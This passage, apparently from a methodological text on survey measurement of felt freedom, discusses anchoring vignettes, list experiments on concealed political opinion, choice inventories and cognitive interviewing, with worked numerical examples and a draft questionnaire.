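Chinese respondents claimed to have more say in government than Mexican respondents did, even though Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office and nothing like that had happened in China. The order reversed when King and colleagues compared each person's own rating with the ratings that person gave the invented people. Two in five Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses, one of the invented people.

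In a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex and education, the Chinese were 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexicans in the raw answers, and 0.36 below them after the correction. Chinese respondents needed less influence to choose each higher answer. For example, they were much more willing to call a tiny amount of influence "little say", where Mexicans would have said "no say at all".

King and colleagues had no independent measure of influence to check the corrected ranking against. They trust it because it agrees with what is widely known about the two political systems. That seems reasonable for influence over a government, which is a fact about the world, but it would be a poor way to check ratings of felt freedom, since people can feel free in a country with no real elections.

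### Working the correction by hand

Suppose that Irene and Paul each rate their own freedom at 7 out of 10, then rate the same three invented people.

| | Irene | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Own freedom | 7 | 7 |
| Least free invented person | 2 | 5 |
| Middle invented person | 4 | 8 |
| Freest invented person | 6 | 9 |
| Corrected position | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

The simplest correction uses only the rank of each respondent's self-rating among their ratings of the invented people, not the size of the numbers. With three invented people, there are seven possible positions. Position 1 is below the least free person, position 2 is level with that person, position 3 is between that person and the middle one, and so on up to position 7, above all three. Irene's 7 is higher than all three of her ratings, so she is in position 7. Paul's 7 falls between his 5 and his 8, so he is in position 3. They gave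 the same answer but are four positions apart, because Paul gives high numbers to everyone.

The positions rank people by how free they are but don't measure how far apart they are. Irene might be slightly freer than the freest invented person or far freer, and a position of 7 doesn't mean more than twice as much freedom as a position of 3.

To get distances, researchers can stretch each person's scale until the invented people line up. If the least free person is at 0 and the freest at 1, a respondent's corrected score is

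(own rating − rating of least free) ÷ (rating of freest − rating of least free)

Irene gets (7 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2) = 1.25, and Paul gets (7 − 5) ÷ (9 − 5) = 0.5. But the middle person should get the same score on both scales, and the formula gives 0.5 on Irene's and 0.75 on Paul's. Irene or Paul may have answered carelessly, or they may space their numbers differently, which simple stretching can't fix. The seven positions avoid this problem because they use only the order of the ratings.

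Ties cause a different difficulty. If Paul had rated both the least free and the middle person at 7, he would tie with both, and his position could be anything from 2 to 4. Respondents who rank the invented people in the wrong order create similar uncertainty. An analyst has to leave such respondents out, spread them over the possible positions, or use a statistical model to estimate their positions.

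### Invented people with more and less political freedom

*anchors*, a free statistical program that Wand, King and Lau wrote for analysing this kind of data, comes with a set of vignettes about political freedom. Respondents first say how free they think they are to express themselves without fear of government reprisal, from "completely free" to "not free at all". They then answer the same question about six people in the vignettes who disagree with their government.

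Kay often criticises officials in the newspapers and sees little reason to expect trouble. Michael knows the authorities dislike criticism, but he doesn't think they would punish it, and he gives his opinions without caring who is listening. Bob has heard of occasional arrests, so he writes to newspapers under a false name. Connie avoids political talk in public because the police arrested her friend. Vito knows several men officials have taken away, and he shares his views only with family and close friends. Sonny lives in fear and never mentions the government, even at home.

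This is the intended order, from most to least free, and many respondents disagreed with it. Of 3,500 people, only 773 rated at least some of the six differently and never contradicted the order. Another 233 gave all six the same rating.

Most disagreements were about people next to each other in the list. Some 32% of respondents rated Michael as freer than Kay, while 24% rated Kay as freer. 34% thought Vito was freer than Connie, perhaps because he has people he can talk to, and 18% thought Connie was freer. When Wand and colleagues swapped both pairs, the number of respondents who never contradicted the order rose to 1,246. Respondents agreed much more about the two ends of the list. About 78% rated Kay as freer than Sonny, 17% rated them the same, and between 5% and 6% rated Sonny as freer, which is hard to explain except by carelessness or misunderstanding.

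With so many ties and reversals, a smaller set of people can work better than all six. When Wand and colleagues used only Michael, Kay, Bob and Sonny, they could assign 2,487 respondents to a single position, while the other 1,013 had uncertain positions. Using all six people nearly doubled the number of uncertain cases.

The three regions in the data are named after the superstates in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, so readers can't tell which countries the respondents came from, but the results still show how they used the scale. In the fitted model, respondents in "Oceania" are 0.72 units freer than those in "Eastasia", where one unit is the spread of the random error in people's ratings of themselves. The boundaries between answers differ by only 0.11 to 0.21 units between the two regions. Respondents in Oceania were slightly more demanding, so the raw answers would have slightly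 understated the gap but given the right order. Between China and Mexico, the lowest boundary alone differed by 1.06 units on a similar scale.

Scale use may therefore be less of a problem for a fairly concrete question about reprisals than for a vague one about having a say. But this evidence comes from one dataset with anonymous regions, and regional averages could hide larger differences between countries. The question and its vignettes are also about freedom of speech, rather than the choices of job, husband or place to live that the Gallup and World Values Survey questions bring to mind.

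### Two assumptions and how well they hold

The correction depends on people rating themselves and the invented people by the same standard, which King and colleagues call response consistency. A modest man might need more evidence to say that he has "a lot of say" than to say it about Alison, and the correction would then put him too low.

The method also depends on everyone understanding the descriptions in the same way, apart from random error (vignette equivalence). One group might think Imelda's petition shows that she has influence through elections, while another might assume that she knows somebody important. For health surveys, the researchers considered describing a healthy person as someone who can run 20 kilometres. But in interviews, some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who even considered running that far must be peculiar, if not mentally ill, so they would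 have rated this person as less healthy than someone who runs 5 kilometres.

This assumption seems especially likely to fail for personal freedom. Suppose a vignette describes a young woman whose parents are choosing her husband. Some respondents will see her as unfree, and others will think her parents are sparing her a difficult search and would listen if she objected. If those readings follow national customs, the correction will treat a disagreement about what freedom is as a difference in how people use the rating scale.

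The ordering of the invented people is a partial check on whether respondents read the descriptions the same way. In China and Mexico, the model placed all five in the order the researchers had intended, though the calculation did not require that order. Disagreement about the order doesn't always mean people read the descriptions differently, because random error can also swap two people who are close together. Disagreement is more worrying when it varies with nationality, age or some other characteristic of the respondents.

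The best test compares corrected answers with something that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. King and colleagues did this for eyesight in surveys of 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia. Respondents rated how much difficulty they had recognising someone they knew across a road. A random half also took an eye test using a chart with rows of shrinking Es. The average Chinese respondent saw at 6 metres what a person with normal sight sees at 10.8 metres, compared with 8 metres for the average Slovak. Eyesight was clearly worse in China, partly because few people there could get glasses.

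The raw ratings showed almost no difference between the countries (0.01 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05). After the vignette correction, the Chinese had worse eyesight by 0.46 standard deviations, which agrees with the eye chart. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide for users of the method, claims that the raw ratings reversed the order of the countries, but the published figures show a tie. Even so, the result shows that the correction can recover the direction of a difference between two countries when the question is about something physical. There is no equivalent of an eye chart for felt freedom, so researchers can't test the method's assumptions in the same way.

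### Why vignettes can't cure substitution

The guide also gives a simple way to see what happens when the first assumption fails. A person's rating of themselves consists of the true level plus a shift caused by their way of using the scale. Their ratings of the invented people reveal a shift too, and the correction subtracts it:

corrected rating = true level + shift for oneself − shift for the invented people

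If the two shifts are equal, they cancel out and leave the true level. If they are only similar, the result is still better than the raw rating. According to the guide, the shifts are usually similar, because the same person with the same habits gives both kinds of answer.

Attribute substitution undermines this argument. A man might feel only moderately free, at 4 out of 10, but be very satisfied with his life, at 8. He also adds 1 to every rating he gives. When an interviewer asks how free he feels, he goes by his satisfaction and says 9. He then rates three invented people whose options deserve 3, 5 and 7. He doesn't know how satisfied they are, so he judges them by their options and says 4, 6 and 8.

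His shift for the invented people is 1. His shift for himself is 5, made up of 1 for generosity and 4 for the difference between his satisfaction and his freedom. The corrected rating is 4 + 5 − 1 = 8, which equals his satisfaction with life, because the correction removes his generosity but not the substitution of satisfaction for freedom. The position method places him above all three invented people, in position 7. An honest report of how free he feels would place him between the least free and the middle one, in position 3.

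The usual checks wouldn't catch him either. He judged the invented people by their options and put them in the right order, as did everyone else who judged them that way. Even a respondent who judged them by how contented they must be would probably get the order right, because people with more options sound happier. A survey's vignettes could therefore pass every test while many respondents were rating their own satisfaction.

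Halo causes the same problem to the extent that it affects only how people rate their own lives. A woman who rates everything in her own life favourably but is realistic about strangers will look freer after the correction than she feels. If she is also generous about strangers, the correction removes that part of the halo.

### Do people under authoritarian rule expect less?

People in authoritarian countries often express more confidence in their governments than people in democracies do. Earlier researchers suggested that these people lie, that their governments have indoctrinated them, or that their governments perform better. In *Do people in authoritarian countries have lower standards when evaluating their governments?*, Zhou (2024) tested whether they apply a lower standard.

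Zhou first ran an online survey with vignettes in China, Vietnam, Russia, Mexico and the United States. People in the authoritarian countries tended to use lower standards when they rated their trust in the government and its responsiveness. This was especially true when Zhou compared fully authoritarian countries with full democracies. A second survey compared Beijing with Taipei, which share much of their language and culture but have very different political systems. Zhou concluded that fast economic growth, not authoritarian rule, was the likely cause of the lower standards.

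The growth explanation needs more evidence than a comparison of two cities, because Beijing and Taipei differ in both politics and growth. Zhou also examined Taiwan's economic history as a check. If the explanation is right and applies to ratings of freedom, which Zhou didn't study, a country's freedom rating could rise during a boom because people had become easier to please. This would be the opposite of what happens when reform makes people want more.

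In survey answers, a false belief can look much like a low standard. Yeung (2022) combined more than 30,000 survey answers from 22 countries that aren't democracies and found that the more tightly a government controlled the media, the more people overestimated how democratic their country was. Someone who has never heard about the government's arrests may apply a demanding standard to a false picture of it from television. Their answer is wrong about how democratic the country is, but they may really feel free, like Locke's man who doesn't know that his door is locked.

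It may also be wrong to always correct for different standards when measuring how free people feel. If two people in a room at 18 degrees call it "cold" and "warm", they may feel the same and use the words differently, or one of them may be shivering. Similarly, an Athenian who expects a lot from life might feel constrained in circumstances where someone in Phnom Penh feels free. If both also judge the invented people in the vignettes by what they expect from life, the correction will bring their answers together and erase a real difference in feeling. Vignettes are good at putting people's circumstances on a common scale, but whether they do the same for feelings depends on whether a demanding person feels less free or just gives lower ratings.

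#### How far scale use differs between countries

Lin and Lee, in *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national (in)comparability of survey measures*, measured how much nationality affects people's ratings of invented cases. They split the systematic variation in the ratings into a part due to differences between the cases and a part due to respondents' countries. The country share is 0 when every country rates the cases alike and 1 when only nationality affects the ratings. In early 2020 they asked about 2,000 people in each of nine European countries to place three invented parties on a left-right scale. They also reanalysed five earlier studies.

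| What people rated | Share due to country |
|---|---|
| Say in government, China and Mexico | 0.90 |
| Left-right position of parties, nine European countries | 0.11 |
| Political interest, two studies | 0.07 and 0.03 |
| Democracy, African countries | 0.05 |
| Left-right position of parties, rated by experts | 0.01 |

China and Mexico are clearly the exception, but their 0.90 is partly a result of the design. The model places the five invented people without clean water within 0.66 units of each other, while the six in the political freedom set span more than 2 units. When the invented people hardly differ, even a moderate difference between countries accounts for most of the variation. The famous reversal is good evidence that scale use can ruin a comparison, but poor evidence of how often this happens.

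Some countries stood out even where the overall share was small. Hungarians and Poles placed the parties differently from western Europeans, and respondents in China, Japan and South Korea rated political interest differently from Europeans and North Americans. Researchers should be more careful when comparing freedom between these groups of countries than when comparing France with Spain.

People in the same country can also use a scale differently. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* (2016) describes three national surveys of Qatari citizens, an unusually uniform population. Age, sex, education and social class all affected how people used the scales for economic wellbeing and political influence, and ignoring this led to wrong conclusions. If the same is true of freedom, a gap in reported freedom between graduates and school-leavers, or between men and women,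 could partly reflect different standards, which a national average would not show.

### How a list can protect an answer

Vignettes do little to correct for fear, because a frightened person can answer frankly about Sonny while still hiding what he thinks about his own life. Researchers who suspect guarded answers often use a list experiment, which lets people reveal an opinion without telling the interviewer what it is.

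Suppose a survey randomly splits respondents into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, for example that they drink tea every day, own a bicycle and watched football last month. They say how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other group sees the same three statements and a fourth, "I feel free to decide how to live my life," and also gives only a number.

If the average is 1.4 in the group with three statements and 2.0 in the group with four, the extra statement added 0.6. People were assigned to the lists at random, so both groups should drink tea and watch football about equally often, and the difference means that about 60% of people feel free. If 85% say they feel free when an interviewer asks them directly, the gap of 25 percentage points is an estimate of the share of people who were hiding their answer.

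No one learns which respondents those were, which is the method's strength but also makes its estimate less precise. The harmless statements add noise unrelated to freedom. With 1,000 people in each group, the 60% would have a margin of error of roughly seven or eight points, compared with about two points for the direct question. A researcher who wants to compare regions or age groups therefore needs a very large sample.

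The protection also fails when no item on the list applies to someone. A man who doesn't feel free, drinks no tea, owns no bicycle and hates football would have to answer "none", which reveals that he doesn't feel free. If he is frightened, he will say "one" instead, and the estimate will be too high. Some people may not trust the method, however well the researcher explains it.

Careless answers bias the result in the other direction when most people agree with the extra statement. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on the short list and 2 on the long one, so they affect the result as if half of them agreed. If 90% of people really agreed but three in ten answered at random, the list would give 78%. The 12-point difference would look like the effect of fear, even if nobody was afraid.

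### What list experiments find in authoritarian states

Surveys that ask people in China directly find overwhelming support for the government. Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, collects several such results, including trust at 94.6% in 2018 and satisfaction with the national government at 93% in surveys by a centre at Harvard. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* reports two experiments that tested whether such answers are sincere. More than 90% of respondents said they supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but support was between 50% and 70% when the researchers asked indirectly, using lists. The researchers regard even this lower range as an upper bound.

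Careless answers could explain some of that drop, but probably not all of it. Half of the respondents would have to answer at random to bring a true 90% down to 70%, and all of them would have to do so to bring it down to 50%.

Other list experiments have found much less concealment. Wenfang Tang included one in the Chinese interviews of the World Values Survey in 2012 and 2013, and found only about four points more distrust of the central government than direct questions did. In Russia, Timothy Frye and colleagues estimated support for Vladimir Putin at roughly 80%, compared with 87% from direct questions. Concealment may have grown in China since Tang's survey, or differences in wording and interview method may have changed people's answers. These results don't support lowering survey figures from all authoritarian countries by the same amount.

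A single discount wouldn't work even within one country. The University of Southern California's Dornsife College reports that Han Chinese, the country's majority, were less likely than ethnic minorities to express support for Xi Jinping when researchers asked directly. In the list experiment, support was about 20 points higher among the Han. Minorities, who had more to fear, had apparently exaggerated their support more, so the direct answers ranked the two groups in the wrong order. Freedom ratings could misrank a persecuted minority and its neighbours in the same way.

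### Would people hide how free they feel?

These list experiments measured support for a party, a leader or a government, not how free people felt to run their own lives. The political freedom vignettes are more relevant, but they address differences in people's standards rather than guarded answers, and their question about reprisals might itself make a nervous person answer cautiously.

Fear may affect answers even to a question about personal freedom, because Gallup's question begins with the name of the country and "freedom" is a political word in many places. It should matter less than for questions that invite open criticism, since a Vietnamese engineer who says she would like more choice of work hasn't obviously criticised anyone. A low number of refusals doesn't prove that people feel safe, because a cautious respondent would be wise to say "satisfied" instead of refusing to answer.

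A rough calculation suggests that fear alone is unlikely to explain why Cambodians rank so far above Greeks in Gallup's figures for satisfaction with freedom. The Chinese experiments suggest that surveys overstate support for the party by 20 to 40 points. If Cambodia's figure of just above 90% were overstated by as much, the real share would be between 50% and 70%, still above Greece's 48%. The calculation can't show how satisfied Cambodians are, because the 20 to 40 points come from a different country and a question on a different subject.

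People also guard their answers for reasons other than fear of the government. A wife in Sweden or Saudi Arabia may say that she decides for herself how to live because her husband is in the room. A man may be ashamed to admit that his mother still runs his life, particularly where people admire independence. Elsewhere, a daughter may play down her freedom to avoid seeming selfish. These pressures can raise or lower the freedom people report, and they have little to do with how democratic a country is. A list experiment could help here too, because a husband who overheard his wife answer "two" would not know whether she felt free.

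## How to write and test a better question

A list experiment can hide a wife's answer from her husband, but it can't stop her from answering a question about freedom with how happy she is. Preventing that requires a better question. Researchers can improve a question in several ways, but each has a drawback, which may be a longer interview, less comparability with older surveys, or a new source of error in place of the old one.

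### Changing what the question asks

The World Values Survey's question mixes choice with control, so an obvious fix is to ask about each separately. One item might ask how much choice people have in the important decisions of their lives, and another how much difference those decisions make. A student who can study anything but can't find work could then answer 9 and 3, instead of averaging them into a 6. The case for splitting the question doesn't need much evidence, because one number can't record two answers. The extra item adds a few seconds to each interview, but the main drawback is that the new figures can't continue a series that goes back decades.

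The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's guidelines for national statistical offices, *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), recommend phasing in a new wording by giving the old version to half the sample and the new version to the other half. Analysts can then measure the effect of the change and adjust the older data if they need to.

Gallup could drop the word "satisfied" and ask how much freedom people have, so that the question no longer requires them to compare what they have with what they want. But this change is unlikely to be enough, because the World Values Survey doesn't use the word and its results are equally puzzling. Gallup also could no longer compare new answers with the previous twenty years of answers. Satisfaction with freedom is still worth measuring, because a government that doubles people's options and leaves them angrier should want to know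 both facts.

It is better to ask about both satisfaction and freedom, with satisfaction first. Respondents who want to say that life is good can then do so before they reach the freedom question. The evidence for this comes from other subjects. In Graham and Coppock's surveys and in the restaurant experiment, people's answers changed when they had another place to give their opinion.

Satisfaction is now on the respondent's mind and may influence the next answer, although the large effect of this kind among the Illinois students has mostly failed to replicate. The opposite error may be harder to spot. Some respondents will assume that nobody asks the same thing twice and exaggerate the difference between their two answers. The correlation between freedom and satisfaction would then fall, and the new question would seem to work even though nobody had thought harder about freedom.

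The OECD also wants life satisfaction near the start of the interview, right after neutral questions such as age, because questions about income or politics could affect how people rate their lives. But a life satisfaction question doesn't give the Greek who is angry at politicians a place to express his anger. A question about the government would, but it shouldn't come just before the wellbeing questions. The restaurant experiment suggests telling him at the beginning that he can add comments at the end.

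Researchers can also ask, in two questions, how much choice people have and how much they want. Ana (who has 8 and wants 9) and Ben (who has 3 and wants 3) would then no longer look almost the same. It is safer to analyse the two answers separately than to subtract one from the other to get the shortfall, because the difference is noisier than either rating. Suppose that 30% of the variance in each rating is noise, and that the ratings correlate at 0.5. If each rating has a variance of 1, the difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, of which 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, or 60%, is noise.

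A more radical change is to ask about concrete acts, in the form "Could you, if you wanted to?" The contented slave doesn't want to leave the estate, but he can still say that he couldn't. Concrete questions should also reduce attribute substitution, since most people know whether they could spend a night at their sister's. However, people would be reporting what they believe about their options, and a person can have many options and still feel trapped. "Could" is also ambiguous. A woman with no money for the bus and a woman whose father forbids the trip would both say no, so a careful survey would include a follow-up question about what would stop them.

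A question about a recent decision is also easier to answer, because the respondent has to remember one event instead of weighing up a whole life. Kukita and colleagues found that people could report autonomy at single moments in a way that didn't just follow their life satisfaction. But a single decision may be untypical, so researchers need many respondents to get a stable average. Questions about how people felt yesterday have the same weakness, and for those the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) rules out surveys of fewer than 2,000 people and prefers at least 5,000. An item that asks only about decisions people made themselves can also miss the decisions others made for them. A woman whose family won't let her work has made no recent decision about work, so she will answer about something else, perhaps a minor household choice.

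### Instruments that already exist

The OECD's guidelines contain no item for felt freedom, and freedom isn't among the ten areas of life they list for satisfaction ratings. The nearest item is a statement about autonomy, "I am able to do things that I really want and value in life," which respondents rate from 0 ("disagree completely") to 10 ("agree completely"). According to the guidelines' annex, OECD (2025), the psychologists Frank Martela and Richard Ryan developed it as a single-item measure, and it did well in cognitive testing for the 2025 European Social Survey. The annex also says that the working paper behind this part of the guidelines included only constructs distinct from life satisfaction.

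The statement has the same weakness as Gallup's question, even though it doesn't contain the word "satisfied". Ben can do everything he wants, so he should answer 10, while Ana should answer slightly less. Anyone who has learned to want little will look autonomous. The words "really" and "value" probably discourage answers about passing whims, and the statement may be a good measure of whether people's lives suit them, but it can't show how much freedom they have.

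The working paper *Measuring Eudaimonic Components of Subjective Well-being* (Abdallah and Mahoney, 2024) also covers the longer scales of self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness. Autonomy here means endorsing what one does, not simply being free to do what one wants. Yet one statement it quotes from these scales, about being free to decide for oneself how to live, is almost word for word item D16 in the European Social Survey. A monk who has promised to obey his abbot might truthfully disagree with that statement, even though he endorses everything he does. The other statements in a scale can make up for this, which is one advantage of asking several.

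The relative autonomy index comes from the same theory and is better at separating the monk from a prisoner, because it asks people why they do things. In the version used in the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, respondents rate from 1 to 4 how far they act because they have to, because they want others to approve, and because they think it is right or worthwhile. The score is

3 × (own values) − 1 × (approval) − 2 × (pressure)

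and runs from −9 to 9. Suppose the monk and the prisoner both get up at five. The monk rates pressure at 1, approval at 2 and his own values at 4, which gives 12 − 2 − 2 = 8. The prisoner rates them at 4, 1 and 1, which gives 3 − 1 − 8 = −6. The index measures autonomy and nothing else, so it is a good example of naming one meaning. Its weights are a matter of judgement, though, and someone who rates all three reasons at 4 gets the same score, 0, as someone who rates them all at 1.

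The ladder of power and freedom deals with decisions instead of motives. World Bank researchers used it in group discussions in 20 countries for a study of gender norms. Each group imagines a five-step ladder. People at the bottom have hardly any say in important matters, such as whether to work or end a relationship, and people at the top decide these things for themselves. The group then discusses which step most women or men in their community are on, and which they were on ten years earlier. Describing the top and bottom steps shows everyone what kind of freedom the researchers mean, and because people are judging their neighbours, their own contentment should affect their answers less. However, the result is a shared opinion about a community, and confident members can sway it.

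### What choice inventories find

A choice inventory is a list of concrete decisions, and respondents say who makes each one. Researchers use these inventories mainly with people whose lives are organised by others. *The Relationship Between Personal Wellbeing, Choice and NDIS Individualised Planning and Support* (Riches, Parmenter and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 62 adults with mild to moderate intellectual disability taking part in Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which gives people individual budgets for support. The researchers interviewed 45 of them again at least a year later.

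The inventory has 26 questions, including who decides when the person goes to bed, who holds keys to the house, and whether the person could have a pet. Most are open-ended, because people with intellectual disabilities may say yes to whatever an interviewer suggests. The interviewer scores each answer. The article gives the range of total scores as 0 to 78, but its averages for single questions fit only if each answer is scored from 1 to 3, which makes the lowest possible total 26.

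| Average choice score | Independent living | Family home | Group home |
|---|---|---|---|
| First interview | 69.5 | 64.5 | 55.9 |
| Second interview | 67.6 | 67.6 | 58.5 |

(The article's text gives 57.4 for group homes at the first interview, but the gap is large with either figure.) People living independently, some with support, therefore had far more choice than people in group homes. Rosters and house rules may explain some of the difference. Differences between the residents may also explain some of it, since Riches and colleagues couldn't tell whether people in group homes had more severe disabilities.

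Personal wellbeing did not differ detectably by living arrangement at either interview (p = 0.36 and p = 0.22). The researchers measured it by asking how happy people felt about seven areas of life, such as their health and their safety, with drawings of faces to help them answer. The abstract links living environment to both satisfaction and choice, but the results support only the link to choice.

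Wellbeing may still have differed between the settings. With 17 people in group homes and 30 living independently, the study had a good chance of detecting only a gap of about 17 points or more on the 100-point wellbeing scale (0.85 standard deviations), so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. But the gap in choice was about two standard deviations, and a wellbeing gap that large would almost certainly have shown up. So the inventory measures something that wellbeing ratings largely don't capture.

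The last question in the inventory, which is much like those in the big surveys, asks whether "your life is free so you can choose what you want". Of those who answered, 47% said "definitely" and 48% said most of the time. But 40% had little say in their own budget, 21% had no real say in whether they could have a pet, and 47% of those who answered the question about staff had no say in who worked in their home. People may have thought these things mattered less than going out when they liked, which 95% could do. Still, anyone who asked only the general question would not have learned about these restrictions.

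Riches and colleagues also checked whether each question about choice was linked to wellbeing. They detected a link only for the questions about house rules and door keys, not for the general question about a free life. This is mild evidence that people weren't simply reporting how happy they were, but the sample was small and nearly everyone chose one of two answers, so the study could have missed a real link.

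The two links that did appear are odd. Of the 15 people who made their house rules with help, 11 had wellbeing above the median, compared with 15 of the 40 who had no rules or made them without help. The article's text says that people with a key had higher wellbeing, but its table suggests the opposite, with 6 of the 10 people without a key above the median, compared with 20 of the 49 who had a key and a fair say in who else had one. These numbers are too small to draw conclusions about keys, but they are a reason not to assume that a higher choice score makes a person happier.

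### Whose idea of freedom is it?

One objection to lists like this is that they measure the researcher's idea of freedom. In the Australian inventory, a person who always goes to the doctor with family gets the lowest score for that question, even if she asked her mother to come. Deciding alone generally scores higher than deciding with help. In much of the world, most people think sensible adults consult their families, and they would find this scoring absurd. Riches and colleagues themselves say that the list needs more of life's big decisions, and that some questions, such as who picks the staff, make no sense for someone who lives with their parents.

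Going back to a general question doesn't solve the problem of choosing what to include, because each respondent then uses a private list that nobody else can see. Readers can at least criticize a published list. A short list isn't a complete account of anybody's freedom, so the measure should have a modest label, such as "say in household and work decisions".

Better wording can address some of the objection. Researchers can write the answer options so that a joint decision counts as no less free than a solitary one, and only people who have no say or couldn't refuse get low scores. They can also base the list of acts on interviews with the people they will survey, and leave space for respondents to add any they think are missing.

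Weighting each act by how much it matters to the respondent is more doubtful, because the contented slave's score would rise once he stopped hoping to leave. Researchers could report the results with and without weights. If a group looks free only in the weighted results, they should find out why its members care so little about what they can't do.

The objection is still partly right, because a list can't measure felt freedom. People may feel free or unfree for reasons that aren't on it. Researchers who want to know how free people feel have to ask them, and then find out what they thought the question meant.

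### Finding out what respondents understood

In a cognitive interview, the interviewer asks a survey question and then asks how the person reached their answer. Suppose the nurse rates her freedom an 8. The interviewer asks what she was thinking about, and she says that she can't complain, she has a good husband and a nice flat. The interviewer then asks what "choice" meant to her, and she hesitates before mentioning her shifts for the first time. One interview like this proves little, but if eight people in twenty talk about the good things in their lives and never mention a decision, the question needs rewording.

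Few researchers do this, because each interview takes a long time. In *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?*, Hinck, King and colleagues (2026) argue that survey researchers rely instead on rules, such as writing simply and asking one thing at a time, and rarely test whether the rules work. They adapted a chatbot to conduct the interviews so that they could do many more. When they tried it on some of the most common survey questions, they found large gaps between what researchers meant and what respondents understood.

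*Automated Cognitive Debriefing* (Hinck, Ilavarasan and colleagues, 2024), a poster from an earlier stage of the project, illustrates these gaps. It reports a June 2024 survey of 211 people that used the most common question in political science, which asks Americans whether they generally think of themselves as Republican, Democrat, independent or something else. Researchers mean the question to measure identity, but respondents treated it as a question about beliefs in 175 passages of the transcripts, and about behaviour such as voting or registering with a party in 84. One person could supply several passages, so these aren't counts of people. It is also arguable how many of the passages show mistakes, since holding a party's beliefs may be much of what makes someone think of themselves as a Democrat.

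The chatbot interviews each respondent about one question, and the researchers sort the transcripts by what people took the question to mean. If there are only a few meanings, they rewrite the question so that everyone should read it the same way, and if there are many, they split it into separate questions. They then repeat the process with the revised questions. The World Values Survey question would very likely become at least two questions, since it already asks about both freedom of choice and control.

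In an experiment with 1,800 people, reported in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked some respondents to say more about their answers and asked others to confirm how the chatbot had classified their answers. The answers became more detailed, but people enjoyed the survey slightly less. Some respondents also confirmed wrong classifications, apparently because they tended to agree. A chatbot that asked "Were you thinking about how satisfied you are?" might therefore overestimate how often people substitute satisfaction for freedom. It should ask what came to mind instead, and someone else should classify the answers.

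Cognitive interviews are best at catching misunderstandings, and they may also catch people who deliberately used the question to say something else. They are weaker at detecting attribute substitution, because people who don't notice that they answered a different question can't report it. The nurse may even invent a reasonable explanation afterwards, listing her choices to justify a number that came from her contentment. Researchers need an experiment to detect this kind of substitution.

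### Six questions written out

The questionnaire below combines most of these changes. The interviewer begins by saying, "I'd like to ask how satisfied you are with your life and, separately, how much choice you have in it. Some people have a lot of choice but aren't satisfied, and others have little choice but are satisfied. At the end you can add anything you like."

1. "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" (0 = not at all satisfied, 10 = completely satisfied)
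2. "Think of the important decisions in your life, such as where you live, who you live with and what work you do. How much choice do you feel you have in these decisions?" (0 = no choice at all, 10 = complete choice)
3. "How much choice would you like to have in these decisions?" (same scale)
4. "If you wanted to spend a night away from home next week, could you?" (yes, easily; yes, with difficulty; no)
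5. "If you wanted to move to another town in the next year, could you?" (same answers)
6. "Think of the last important decision that anyone made about your home, your work or your money. Who made it?" (others, without asking me; others, after asking me; I did, together with others; I did, with or without advice)

The first item comes from the OECD, so researchers can compare its results with official statistics. The second measures felt freedom, the third measures what people want, and the last three form a very short choice inventory. Items 4 and 5 are scored 2, 1 or 0. Item 6 is scored 2 if the respondent made the decision alone or with others, 1 if they were consulted and 0 if they had no say. The choice score is the sum of these three items and runs from 0 to 6.

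The scale for the second item labels only the ends, and uses absolutes for them, as the OECD advises. The top label in the World Values Survey, "a great deal of choice", is not an absolute, because someone could have more. The examples in the second item steer people towards thinking about home and work rather than the police, but without them the researcher wouldn't know what anybody was rating.

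### Testing them against the old question

After about two dozen cognitive interviews and any revisions, the second item is ready for a split-ballot experiment. One random group gets the new wording and another gets the World Values Survey's, and both answer all the other items. To test whether order matters, two more groups get the same two wordings but rate their life satisfaction after their freedom. Everyone hears the same introduction, so that it can't explain any difference between the groups.

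The number of people each version needs depends on d, the smallest difference in averages worth detecting, in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual standard of significance, the number is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, this gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392, so about 390 people per version, or 1,560 for all four. If answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the experiment could detect a shift of half a point.

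A shift in the average shows that the wording matters, and analysts need to know its size to connect the new figures to the old ones. But to find out which wording is better, the researchers have to look at correlations. With 390 people per version, they have the same 80% chance of detecting a fall in a correlation from 0.50 to about 0.33. They should write down how they will interpret each result before the fieldwork, because someone who wrote the new question is likely to see almost any pattern as a success. The table compares the two groups that rated their satisfaction first.

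| Result for the new wording | Reading |
|---|---|
| Its correlation with the choice score is at least 0.14 higher than the old wording's, and its correlation with satisfaction is no higher | It measures freedom better than the old question does |
| Its correlation with the choice score is less than 0.06 higher, and among equally satisfied people its answers hardly follow the choice score at all | It still mostly measures satisfaction |
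| Its correlation with satisfaction is lower, but so is its correlation with the choice score | It is noisier, and no better |
| Anything else | Undecided |

A difference of 0.14 is roughly the smallest that chance would be unlikely to produce in groups of this size. An observed difference below 0.06 makes a true improvement of 0.2 or more unlikely. The third row is there because a question that everybody answered at random would have no correlation with satisfaction, and that would not be an improvement. A good question should still have some correlation with satisfaction, since freedom probably does make people more satisfied.

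The choice score is the weak point because it has only three items. If it is a poor sign of felt freedom, even a perfect question will hardly correlate with it under the R = aT + bS model. A test version should therefore include a dozen acts, to be cut to the best few afterwards. The same person also answers every question, so someone who rates her choice generously overall may also rate the details generously. For part of the sample, researchers could put items 4 to 6 to a relative or close friend instead. The OECD rules out such proxy answers for subjective wellbeing because only the person knows how they feel, but a relative or friend can often see who makes the decisions.

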